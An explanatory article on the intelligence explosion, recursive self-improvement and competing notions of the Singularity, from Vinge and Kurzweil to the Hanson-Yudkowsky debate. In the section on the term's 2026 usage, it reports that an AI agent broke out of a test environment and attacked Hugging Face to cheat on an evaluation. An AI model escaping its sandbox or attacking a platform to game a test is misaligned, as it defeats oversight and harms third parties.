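# The intelligence explosion, its physical limits, and how it differs from the technological Singularity

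## What "Singularity", "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement" mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better AI systems, which in turn build still better ones. The technological Singularity is the looser idea that technology will at some point cause a break in history, after which human life will bear little resemblance to what came before. A related term, recursive self-improvement (RSI), spread from theory into company reports and the press as AI models took over part of the work of building their successors.

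These terms name different things, though people often use them interchangeably. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a mechanism in which AI systems help to make better AI systems. An intelligence explosion is a process that the mechanism might produce, if each improvement helps enough with the next. The Singularity is a claim about history. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses the same order, with RSI as "the driving mechanism", the explosion as the process and a singularity as "the hypothesized end state".

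Any step in that chain can fail. AI systems could help build their successors for decades while progress remained slow. An explosion could also stay inside the laboratories. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models a case in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while the abilities that matter to the wider economy lag behind. So evidence for recursive self-improvement is at best partial evidence for an intelligence explosion, and even weaker evidence for a break in history.

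### What people call "the Singularity"

Some people use "Singularity" for technological change that keeps getting faster, a sense the futurist Ray Kurzweil made popular. Others, following the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, use it for a future that nobody can foresee because smarter-than-human minds will shape it. Mathematicians and economists use it for a finite time at which some quantity in a model goes to infinity.

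People were already confusing these terms in 2007, when Yudkowsky, an early theorist of self-improving AI, complained that different ideas were being mashed into "Singularity paste". He sorted the discussion into three schools, Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon (Vinge's unforeseeable future) and the Intelligence Explosion, so the explosion could then pass for one version of the Singularity. His main point was that the schools support one another only in their mild forms. For example, someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to the year 2099 assumes that people can predict what happens after smarter-than-human AI arrives, which the strong event-horizon view denies. They also assume that progress won't speed up once machines do the research at the speed of transistors, which the strong explosion view denies. Saying that the Singularity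 is coming is therefore too vague to be a forecast unless the speaker specifies which view they mean.

Some economists define the Singularity by a change in economic growth. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions from 1965 onwards, including William Nordhaus's, which places the Singularity at the moment when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. Robin Hanson defines it as a sharp departure from past trends, after which the world economy might double in somewhere between a week and a month, compared with about 15 years now. Neither definition requires infinite growth. David Roodman fitted an equation to the history of world output that reaches infinity in finite time, but he did not expect actual output to do so, and a singularity in a model may only mark the point at which the model stops describing the world.

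By 2026 the everyday use had drifted further. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported that Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said "We are now, like, in the singularity", and that Elon Musk had written much the same. Days earlier, an agent running on OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed with Altman, saying that the agent was still pursuing a task people had set and that OpenAI could still shut it down. He would want to see AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, which is yet another meaning of the term. Altman's earlier *The Gentle Singularity* described a singularity that "happens bit by bit" along one smooth curve, which is close to the opposite of a break.

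According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, researchers in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems follow human intentions) have largely stopped using the term "Singularity". From here on, "Singularity" with a capital letter means the futurist idea that technology will cause a break in history. A "mathematical singularity" is a finite time at which a modelled quantity goes to infinity.

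### Kinds of growth

Much of the argument depends on the shape of a curve, and different shapes are easy to confuse early on. The numbers below are invented, and every quantity starts at 1.

| Step | Linear: add 1 | Exponential: double | Super-exponential: multiply by 2, then 3, then 4 and so on | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3.9 |
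| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 14.9 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 5,040 | 47.4 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 362,880 | 92.4 |

Linear growth adds the same amount each time, so its percentage rate falls. Going from 1 to 2 is a rise of 100 per cent, while going from 4 to 5 is a rise of 25 per cent. Exponential growth keeps the percentage rate constant. In super-exponential growth the percentage rate keeps rising, so the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential.

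Even the super-exponential column holds a finite number at every step, however long the table. A mathematical singularity is a much stronger condition. For example, 1/(10 − *t*) equals 1 when *t* is 9, 10 when *t* is 9.9 and 100 when *t* is 9.99, but it has no finite value when *t* is 10. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whom Cunningham quotes, call the first case a "Type I" growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every moment, and the second a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time.

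The S-curve nearly doubles at each step at first, then slows as it approaches a ceiling, a level it cannot pass. (In the table, each step adds the current total multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling still unused.) At step 3 it is still close to the exponential, at 7.7 against 8. By step 8 the exponential has reached 256 and the S-curve has nearly stopped growing. As Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, "The bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential" (a sigmoid is an S-curve). Several years of fast growth therefore can't show whether there is a ceiling ahead.

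Ceilings can come from physics, the hardware or the method. Cunningham and colleagues give a small example of a ceiling on a method. A kernel (a piece of code that performs one basic calculation on a chip) that already runs at 50 per cent efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

For AI capability, a step can stand for one turn of the self-improvement loop, from one system to its improved successor. The time a turn takes, called the generation time, matters as much as the gain per turn. A system that doubles each turn grows fourfold in a year if a turn takes six months, and 4,096-fold if a turn takes one month. If the turns keep getting shorter, doubling each turn produces super-exponential growth over time.

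### Units for measuring progress

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into building or running an AI system. Effective compute is that amount multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company doubles its compute and finds a training method that needs half as much calculation for the same result, its effective compute quadruples.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1,000 is three orders of magnitude above 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total supply of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to about a third each year. Together, these increase effective compute by roughly one order of magnitude a year. The second estimate, which measures software progress, is uncertain. Other estimates of software progress for large models range from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year, partly because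 some researchers count only pretraining (the first and largest phase of training) and others count every stage.

Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity in response to a 1 per cent change in another. If a laboratory hires 1 per cent more researchers and makes discoveries 0.5 per cent faster as a result, the elasticity of its discovery rate with respect to its number of researchers is 0.5.

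One elasticity separates the kinds of growth in the table. It measures how much faster AI algorithms improve as they become more efficient. If doubling their efficiency also doubles the speed of improvement, the elasticity is 1, the percentage growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If the speed less than doubles, the elasticity is below 1 and the percentage rate falls. If it more than doubles, the elasticity is above 1 and growth is super-exponential for as long as that lasts.

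### What counts as recursive self-improvement

In a July note, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, observed that everyone takes recursive self-improvement (RSI) to involve feedback in which models' capabilities help improve models. People disagree about how much feedback counts as RSI.

Some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution AI makes to improving AI. METR places Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in this group. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also used the term this way, for signs that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Altman more cautiously called AI tools that help scientists build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". This loose sense excludes very little. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and Cunningham and colleagues remark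 that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity has contributed to its own improvement.

Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to produce super-exponential growth. Lambert, in Interconnects, argues that this requires a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, each improvement is bigger than the last, and no efficiency is lost along the way. Lambert accepts that models have become central to AI development but thinks they don't meet this standard, because friction builds up as more agents and more compute go into a problem. Lambert therefore calls the process "lossy self-improvement".

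Other writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean full automation. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark apply the term to an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and add, "We are not there yet". Fortune (2026) uses a slightly weaker definition, in which models build the next generation "with little human intervention".

In *Import AI 460*, published in June 2026, Clark (2026) distinguished a "maximalist" RSI, the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" RSI, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories. Clark gave the maximalist kind a 60 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and offered evidence that the prosaic kind had already begun at Anthropic, chiefly an eightfold rise in the amount of code merged. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. Whether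 RSI has begun can therefore depend on which definition is used. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) avoids this problem by treating RSI as a matter of degree, from "progress toward RSI" to "full RSI". OpenAI reports an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days, while people still set the research priorities.

Full automation and super-exponential growth can also occur without each other. Cunningham and colleagues point out, against writers who treat automation as sufficient for such growth, that a laboratory with no humans in it may still slow down if each new idea is harder to find than the last. Favaro and Claark argue that progress could compound even if people still chose the directions, a small share of the work, because each person would be steering far more of it.

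People also disagree about what "self" means. One online post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, contrasts "easy RSI", in which AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs, with "hard RSI", in which an AI redesigns itself and keeps its memories and goals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* leans towards hard RSI, describing a system that improves its own architecture, training process or code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rejects that requirement, arguing that the improvement loop can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, humans, automated tests and computers. This broader reading seems to fit current practice better, since a line of models improves rather than one continuing program.

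A stricter test is whether the ability to improve is itself improving. Zhang and colleagues use a scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, on which "weak" RSI raises performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns, while "strong" RSI raises the capacity to improve. They judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a more measurable test, in which a system must help to build a successor for which the next improvement of similar size takes less effort, or for which the same resources produce a bigger one. The gains must also continue from each system to the next, so a single gain from one model to its successor would not qualify.

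From here on, recursive self-improvement (RSI) means a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at improving AI. It covers both partial and full automation. This is one of the broader definitions, but it excludes most ordinary technology because the new system must be better at improving AI. Because the definition is broad, finding RSI in a laboratory is little evidence of how fast AI will improve.

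METR decided that "RSI" had become too confused for technical use and adopted a separate term, "self-sustaining acceleration", to describe speed. It means AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. A bottleneck, an input that other inputs cannot replace, could prevent it. Anthropic gives code review as an example. If people cannot check code as quickly as Claude writes it, their reading speed will set the pace of the whole loop.

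An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI capability that comes mainly from recursive self-improvement. It need not be infinite, although Cunningham and colleagues define it that way. It can also begin gradually. AISafety.info cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who considers an intelligence explosion "very likely" but expects a slow "takeoff", the usual word for the transition from today's AI to systems far more capable than any human.

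## The case for a technological Singularity

### Von Neumann's remark and Vinge's essay

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's account of a conversation with John von Neumann. In 1958 Ulam, a mathematician, published a tribute to von Neumann, a founder of computer science who had died the year before, and recalled their talking about the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people's lives could not go on as before. He gave no date or mechanism there and did not mention thinking machines.

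Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, quoted von Neumann's remark. To Vinge, von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, but the essential cause of the Singularity was the creation of minds more intelligent than any human. Without them, he thought, people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

Vinge named four ways in which such minds might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might do so together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and Vinge expected the event within thirty years mainly because hardware was steadily improving. Enthusiasts had been predicting AI within thirty years for three decades, so he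 gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also guessed that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building AI. So far that guess looks wrong, since AI has advanced much faster than brain implants or genetic enhancement, but four years remain before 2030.

Vinge expected a sudden change because trial and error can run much faster in a mind than in the world. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, since it tests changes in the world itself. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals. They could also work on designing their own successors, a point Vinge took from the statistician I. J. Good.

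Vinge thought the same gap would prevent anyone from seeing past the event, because people's old models of the world stop applying once more intelligent agents drive what happens. This effect requires minds that are better in kind, not just faster. He called a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weakly superhuman", and doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. As evidence that people cannot see past the event, he cited science-fiction writers, who had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead but now met "an opaque wall across the future" much sooner.

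This argument by analogy seems to support something weaker than an opaque wall. A dog can't guess what its owner will write, but people, unlike dogs, know some physics and can already work out some limits that would bind any mind. Kurzweil takes this milder view, finding it difficult but not impossible to look beyond the Singularity.

Vinge described what we would see if the Singularity did not happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further improvements, and nothing would ever "wake up". Hardware performance did not level off then. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200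 times as much computing power as it had in 2005.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases the case for the Singularity on measured trends and introduces superhuman minds only late in the argument. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) starts from the claim that each stage of an evolutionary process, in biology or technology, supplies better tools for the next, so the pace of progress grows exponentially. For example, engineers use existing computers to design new ones. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more money, which raises the growth rate itself. Kurzweil calls the result double-exponential growth, which is a type of super-exponential growth.

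No single method can sustain accelerating progress. A method such as shrinking transistors follows an S-curve, which eventually flattens. Engineers then turn to another method, which starts its own S-curve where the old one flattened. The envelope, the curve that runs along the whole series, keeps accelerating.

Kurzweil's main example is computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the end of the century. Moore's law covers only the integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, when three-dimensional circuits would take over.

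The law's weak point is that it doesn't explain why a new method must be ready when progress with the old one levels off. The evidence is that this has happened at least four times in computing, which is a short record from one industry. Kurzweil answers that evolutionary processes don't run out of resources the way rabbits in a new habitat run out of grass, because each stage leaves better tools and a changing environment keeps supplying new options. He accepts that matter and energy can hold only so much computation, but he estimates from his models that this limit won't matter for a century or two.

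Kurzweil has also consistently rejected literal infinity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that growth rates would be "finite but so extreme" that the changes would appear to rupture history. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he preferred double-exponential growth to a curve that reaches infinity, and doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. In his 2024 book, he calls "singularity" a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend so radical a change. His mathematics fits this position, since double-exponential growth is finite at every date, as Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

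Because Kurzweil's curve is exponential and never reaches infinity, it has no point that marks the date of the Singularity. He often writes of the "knee of the curve", where growth turns explosive, but the physicist Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, points out that exponentials have no knee. The apparent bend moves with the scale of the chart. Kurzweil therefore needs a benchmark from outside the curve, and he uses the human brain.

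### The dates: 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil based his forecast of human-level AI on separate forecasts for hardware and software. In 2005 he estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2020. He expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain, because the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and would allow good models of every region by the mid-2020s. Computers would then pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text, by the end of the 2020s. His more exact date is 2029, which he first gave in a 1999 book. He has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules he considers much harder than the usual versions of the test.

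For a long time most of the field thought 2029 was far too early. Kurzweil cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts' combined forecast for human-level machine intelligence was around 2060. The consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus was between the 2040s and the 2050s while he was drafting the 2024 book, reached 2029 by May 2022, and later moved as early as 2026. He joked that this put him in the "slow-timelines camp". With three years left, 2029 looks cautious compared with some forecasts from people inside the laboratories, such as Clark's 60 per cent chance of a fully autonomous AI developer by the end of 2028.

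Kurzweil's date has held up better than his reasoning for it. Today's leading models learned from enormous amounts of text and other data, and brain scans contributed little. If he wins his bet, it will be weak evidence for the method he used to predict the date.

AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, reconstructs the separate calculation behind the 2045 date on its page *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil puts the combined capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He estimates that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so one year's new machines would match all human brains. Kurzweil does not count this as the Singularity, because he thinks the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough.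 By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and one year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

AI Impacts finds no clear reason why the events of the mid-2040s would disrupt the world if those of the early 2030s did not, and suggests that Kurzweil's figure of a billion makes more sense as an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened. It also notes that Kurzweil never compares the speed of software progress with that of hardware, so the software could arrive late.

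Kurzweil's own later figures make the hardware side look doubtful too. The calculation needs computing per dollar to grow a billionfold in about fifteen years, or roughly fourfold a year, so doubling times must keep getting shorter. Instead, the doubling time he gave rose from about a year in 2005 to about sixteen months in 2024. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a commentary on his forecasts, notes that $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023, but by his own data it bought two orders of magnitude less. The 2045 date requires 10²⁶, while sixteen-month doublings from the actual 2023 level would reach about 10¹⁹ by then, which the commentary treats as the most anyone could expect.

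Software gains might make up the difference. If the threefold yearly gain that Cunningham and colleagues cite continued from 2023 to 2045, it would add about ten orders of magnitude, more than the missing seven. This would support Kurzweil's date for a different reason than the one he gave, and it assumes that a very uncertain rate holds for more than two decades.

The change predicted for 2045 has also become smaller, though it is still enormous. In 2005, the prediction was that machines made in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. The 2024 book's prediction is that by 2045, people who have connected their brains to computers will have extended their minds "many millions-fold".

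### Milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil's broadest claim is that the acceleration runs from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. As evidence, he plots how long ago each major event in biology and technology happened against the time until the next one. On logarithmic scales, where each step along an axis is a factor of ten, the points lie close to a straight line. About two billion years passed between the first life and the next milestone, complex cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web.

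Critics reply that the choice of milestones determines the curve. People know recent history in more detail than the distant past, so a list of "major events" will tend to cluster near the present whatever the true pace of change. Kurzweil anticipated this objection and combined fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. This partly answers the charge that he picked convenient events, but it can't remove a bias that all modern list-makers share. The lists are also not independent, since two of the fifteen are by Modis, who compiled his milestones from thirteen other sources.

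The layout of the chart adds to the problem. Life began roughly four billion years ago, and the next milestone came two billion years later. The personal computer was about thirty years old when Kurzweil wrote, and the next milestone came fourteen years after it. In both cases, the gap is about half the time from the earlier event to the present. Events spaced this way always cluster near the chart's zero, which is the year from which the author counts back. A historian in 1900 might well have drawn a similar line with events clustering near 1900.

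The writer Kevin Kelly made much the same complaint in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near", and cited a version of the chart that the journalist Kevin Drum had extended. In his *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" and agreed that nobody can extend such a plot in that way. He turned instead to the growth of information technology. When the early internet doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it doubled from 10 million to 20 million, on an identical-looking curve, and the consequences were far greater. This is a good defence of the computing trends, but it gives little support to the milestone chart.

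Modis went further and used the milestones against Kurzweil. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, takes 28 of them, assumes that all are equally important, and scores the complexity each one added by how quickly the next one followed. An exponential and an S-curve fit these scores about equally well, except at the most recent point, which the exponential overshoots. They give very different forecasts:

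| Next milestones | If growth is exponential | If growth follows an S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis sees no event since the 1990s on the scale of the internet, DNA or nuclear energy, and concludes that the exponential has failed and that change is now at its peak. But his method has no rule for recognising a new milestone, and someone who counted smartphones or the AI systems of the 2020s would get a different answer. The method also implies that nobody can score a milestone until the next one has arrived. His curve doesn't rule out important AI either. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis suggests that the milestone due around 2033 could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

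Modis's more general objection, in the 2012 paper, is that every natural exponential turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. The same applies to Kurzweil's series of S-curves, because the envelope around them is also an S-curve and eventually levels off. From the histories of American oil production, transistor counts and world population, Modis estimated that a process at its apparent "knee" has already reached 7 to 13 per cent of its ceiling. It could then grow at most about fourteenfold from there, and he applied this limit to any trend that supposedly leads to a Singularity.

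Computing per dollar has since far exceeded that limit, rising 11,200-fold after 2005. Modis's forecasts for the internet also failed. He held that use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, but it later passed 90 per cent. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) rightly argues that faith in S-curves deserves the same scrutiny as faith in exponentials. According to Kurzweil, he and Modis disagree only about how long the levelling-off will take. Modis is probably right that the envelope has a ceiling, but fitting curves to its early part has been a poor way to find it.

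### Nordhaus's economic tests

Nordhaus instead searched economic statistics for signs of the Singularity, which he puts at economic growth of 20 per cent a year. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, he asked what those statistics should show if rapid improvement in computing were about to speed up the whole economy.

Whether a Singularity occurs depends on how well computing can replace other goods and workers. Consumers would have to spend a growing share of their money on the goods that improve fastest. If that share shrinks, services that improve slowly, such as health care and education, come to dominate the economy and hold growth down. Machines would also have to replace workers easily enough for owners of capital to receive a rising share of income, and productivity growth should pick up.

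Most of the tests were negative. Spending was not moving towards the fastest-improving goods, and productivity growth was not accelerating. Capital's share of income was rising, as the hypothesis requires, but so slowly that reaching the threshold would take many decades. Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near.

Defenders can reply that his data predate current AI systems, and that an acceleration which began inside AI laboratories would show up late in national statistics. Both points are reasonable, and they limit what the tests can show about the next ten years, but they don't explain the past. By Kurzweil's figures, a dollar buys around 1.6 trillion times as much computing power as it did in 1959, yet growth in the rich economies has not risen along with it. If the law of accelerating returns governs technology in general, its defenders need to explain why growth hasn't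 risen.

One possible explanation is that computers have so far helped people think without replacing them, so human thought has remained the bottleneck. Kurzweil says that hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and that the software of intelligence matters more. If this explanation is right, growth should speed up only once machines can do the thinking too.

### Which parts need self-improving AI

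Neither von Neumann's remark nor most of Kurzweil's computing curve requires AI. The curve begins with the calculating machines of the 1890 American census and has risen steadily because human engineers used ever better tools. Even the 2029 forecast requires only that people build human-level AI, by any method.

Beyond that point the law does depend on self-improvement, because without it progress would eventually slow to the speed of human research. Kurzweil grants that unenhanced humans cannot think fast enough to keep up with an ever-rising pace, but expects machines, or people merged with them, to take over the work. Machines will have access to their own designs and, he expects, improve them in ever shorter cycles. In a Q&A about the 2005 book, Kurzweil says that the moment when unenhanced people can no longer follow this progress "will mark the Singularity".

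Vinge's argument requires minds that can make better minds, but they need not be AI. They could be enhanced humans or networks of people and computers, and he thought the Singularity was more likely to start with one of these. Since those routes now lag far behind AI, his 2030 deadline depends in practice on AI, as does Kurzweil's curve after 2029. Neither man could predict from trends in chip prices how much faster AI research would go once AI did it.

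## The case for an intelligence explosion

### Good's argument

The argument for an intelligence explosion needs no trend in chip prices. It starts from what a machine could do once it was better than people at designing machines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made it in a few lines. With the steps that he left implicit filled in, it runs like this:

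1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
4. If people designed it, it could therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. Its successor could do the same, and so could every machine after that.
6. So machine intelligence would leave human intelligence far behind.

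Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often omit this condition, but a fuller quotation on Bookmate, an e-book service, includes it.

The gap in the argument is between steps 5 and 6. Even if every machine is better than the one before, the machines could keep improving without ever passing a fixed limit, just as the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, ... keeps rising but never reaches 2. Good's argument therefore needs the unstated premise that each machine's gain in design skill is large enough to keep the process going.

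A teacher in a Berkeley audience once showed how much depends on this premise by pointing out that Good's wording works equally well for a "superteacher", who could train even better teachers and so set off a "teaching explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers, who tells the story in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answers that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the capacity of the brain probably limits the process anyway. AI design may well differ from teaching in both respects, but Good's argument doesn't show that it does.

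### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) makes the missing premise its main question, under the name "returns on cognitive reinvestment". If an AI uses its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, how much extra thinking does it gain, and how soon can it reinvest that?

Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. Fermi slowly pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod until *k* reached 1.0006. The neutron level then doubled every two minutes until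 he shut the pile down.

Yudkowsky describes three possible futures for AI, depending on *k*. If *k* is well below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle", because each small improvement requires exponentially more computing than the last. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI speeds up economic growth gradually, as earlier inventions did. If *k* is far above 1 and the returns come quickly, there is an intelligence explosion.

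The speed of the returns matters as much as their size. The reaction in the Chicago pile grew slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of its neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, returns that depend on building new chip factories are slow, while those from rewriting software or renting existing computers are fast. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to choose the fast ones. An investment that returns 1.001 times the stake every hour grows about 6,300-fold in a year if the returns are reinvested, far more than one that pays back a hundredfold at the end of the year.

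He cautions that the reactor is an illustration and that uranium is not evidence about minds, so the evidence that *k* could be high has to come from elsewhere.

### Evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky bases most of his case for an intelligence explosion on the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection improves brains by blind trial and error, and he sees no sign in the fossil record that each successive improvement took, say, ten times as long as the one before. He admits that such comparisons depend on which fossils count as milestones, so he adds two arguments that don't depend on that choice.

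The first argument concerns the human brain, which uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Our ancestors' brains grew until they were about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. If extra thinking had been worth little, a mutation that let a brain do the same thinking with less tissue should have led to smaller brains, leaving more energy for other uses, such as the immune system. Since brains grew, better brain algorithms must have made additional tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. For example, more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting.

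The second argument is that brain evolution would have stalled if each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller benefit than the last. A mutation that raises an animal's fitness by 3 per cent has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the whole population, and smaller advantages have proportionally smaller chances, so most of the later improvements would have disappeared.

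Yudkowsky then argues that a self-improving AI's progress should accelerate because it would use each gain to find the next one, whereas natural selection improved brains at a steady pace without getting better at improving them. He expects such an AI either to stall without outside help or to improve very rapidly, with only a narrow range of outcomes in between. He also thinks Good set the starting point too high. Natural selection produced human minds without any intelligence of its own, so an AI might only need to be good at designing AI, not better than people at everything, to start the process.

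The evolutionary evidence counts against the view that every gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware, since a fourfold increase in brain size came with a very large gain in ability. It is much weaker evidence about what happens above the human level. Fitness is not the same as intelligence, and Yudkowsky grants that competition for mates may have given small mental advantages an outsized reward. Selection may also have favoured brains more strongly over time, in which case the selection pressure was not steady. His remaining argument is that it would be strange for the difficulty of improving minds to rise sharply just past the human level. That would be strange, but the difficulty could instead rise gradually at every level, which requires no such coincidence.

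### Hanson's rival forecast

Hanson contested this view in a debate with Yudkowsky, mainly on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, followed by a live debate in 2011, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky claimed, as quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, that one AI would probably become far smarter than everything around it within weeks or hours. He called this "FOOM".

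Hanson thought the whole economy would speed up together. He looked at earlier changes in the pace of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and asked what another such change would look like. He pictured a society of "ems", software copies of scanned human brains, in which companies could turn computers into skilled workers almost at once. Hanson forecast that the economy would double in a matter of weeks, so both men expected something very fast by ordinary standards. They disagreed about whether a single system would pull ahead of the rest.

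Hanson doubted it because he thought that "Minds, like cities, best improve gradually", since they consist of many interdependent parts. Theories that improve many abilities at once are rare. If progress comes from thousands of separate inventions, then many people and firms will make them, and nobody will own more than a small share. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, which collects his remarks, replies that an AI wouldn't need one grand theory, since it could make thousands of small improvements to itself quickly.

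Yudkowsky replied that considering only copies of human-level minds leaves out the most important possibilities. Computing power can also go into faster, larger or better-designed minds. People now hire more researchers because they can't hire one with a brain three times the usual size. No number of chimpanzees can do one scientist's work, so quality presumably matters more than quantity. Hanson responded that leaving these factors out of his formal model didn't mean he thought them negligible, since every modeller must leave something out.

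The two also disagreed about method. Hanson distrusted theories that nobody had tested on familiar cases, and preferred to extend patterns from history. Yudkowsky objected that people choose different patterns. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and one online commenter chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", none of which had come true. Yudkowsky also pointed out that a historical curve may stop predicting growth once the process behind it changes, and that every past growth rate reflects human brains of a roughly constant design. This is a fair reason to doubt Hanson's numbers, but it doesn't provide an alternative estimate.

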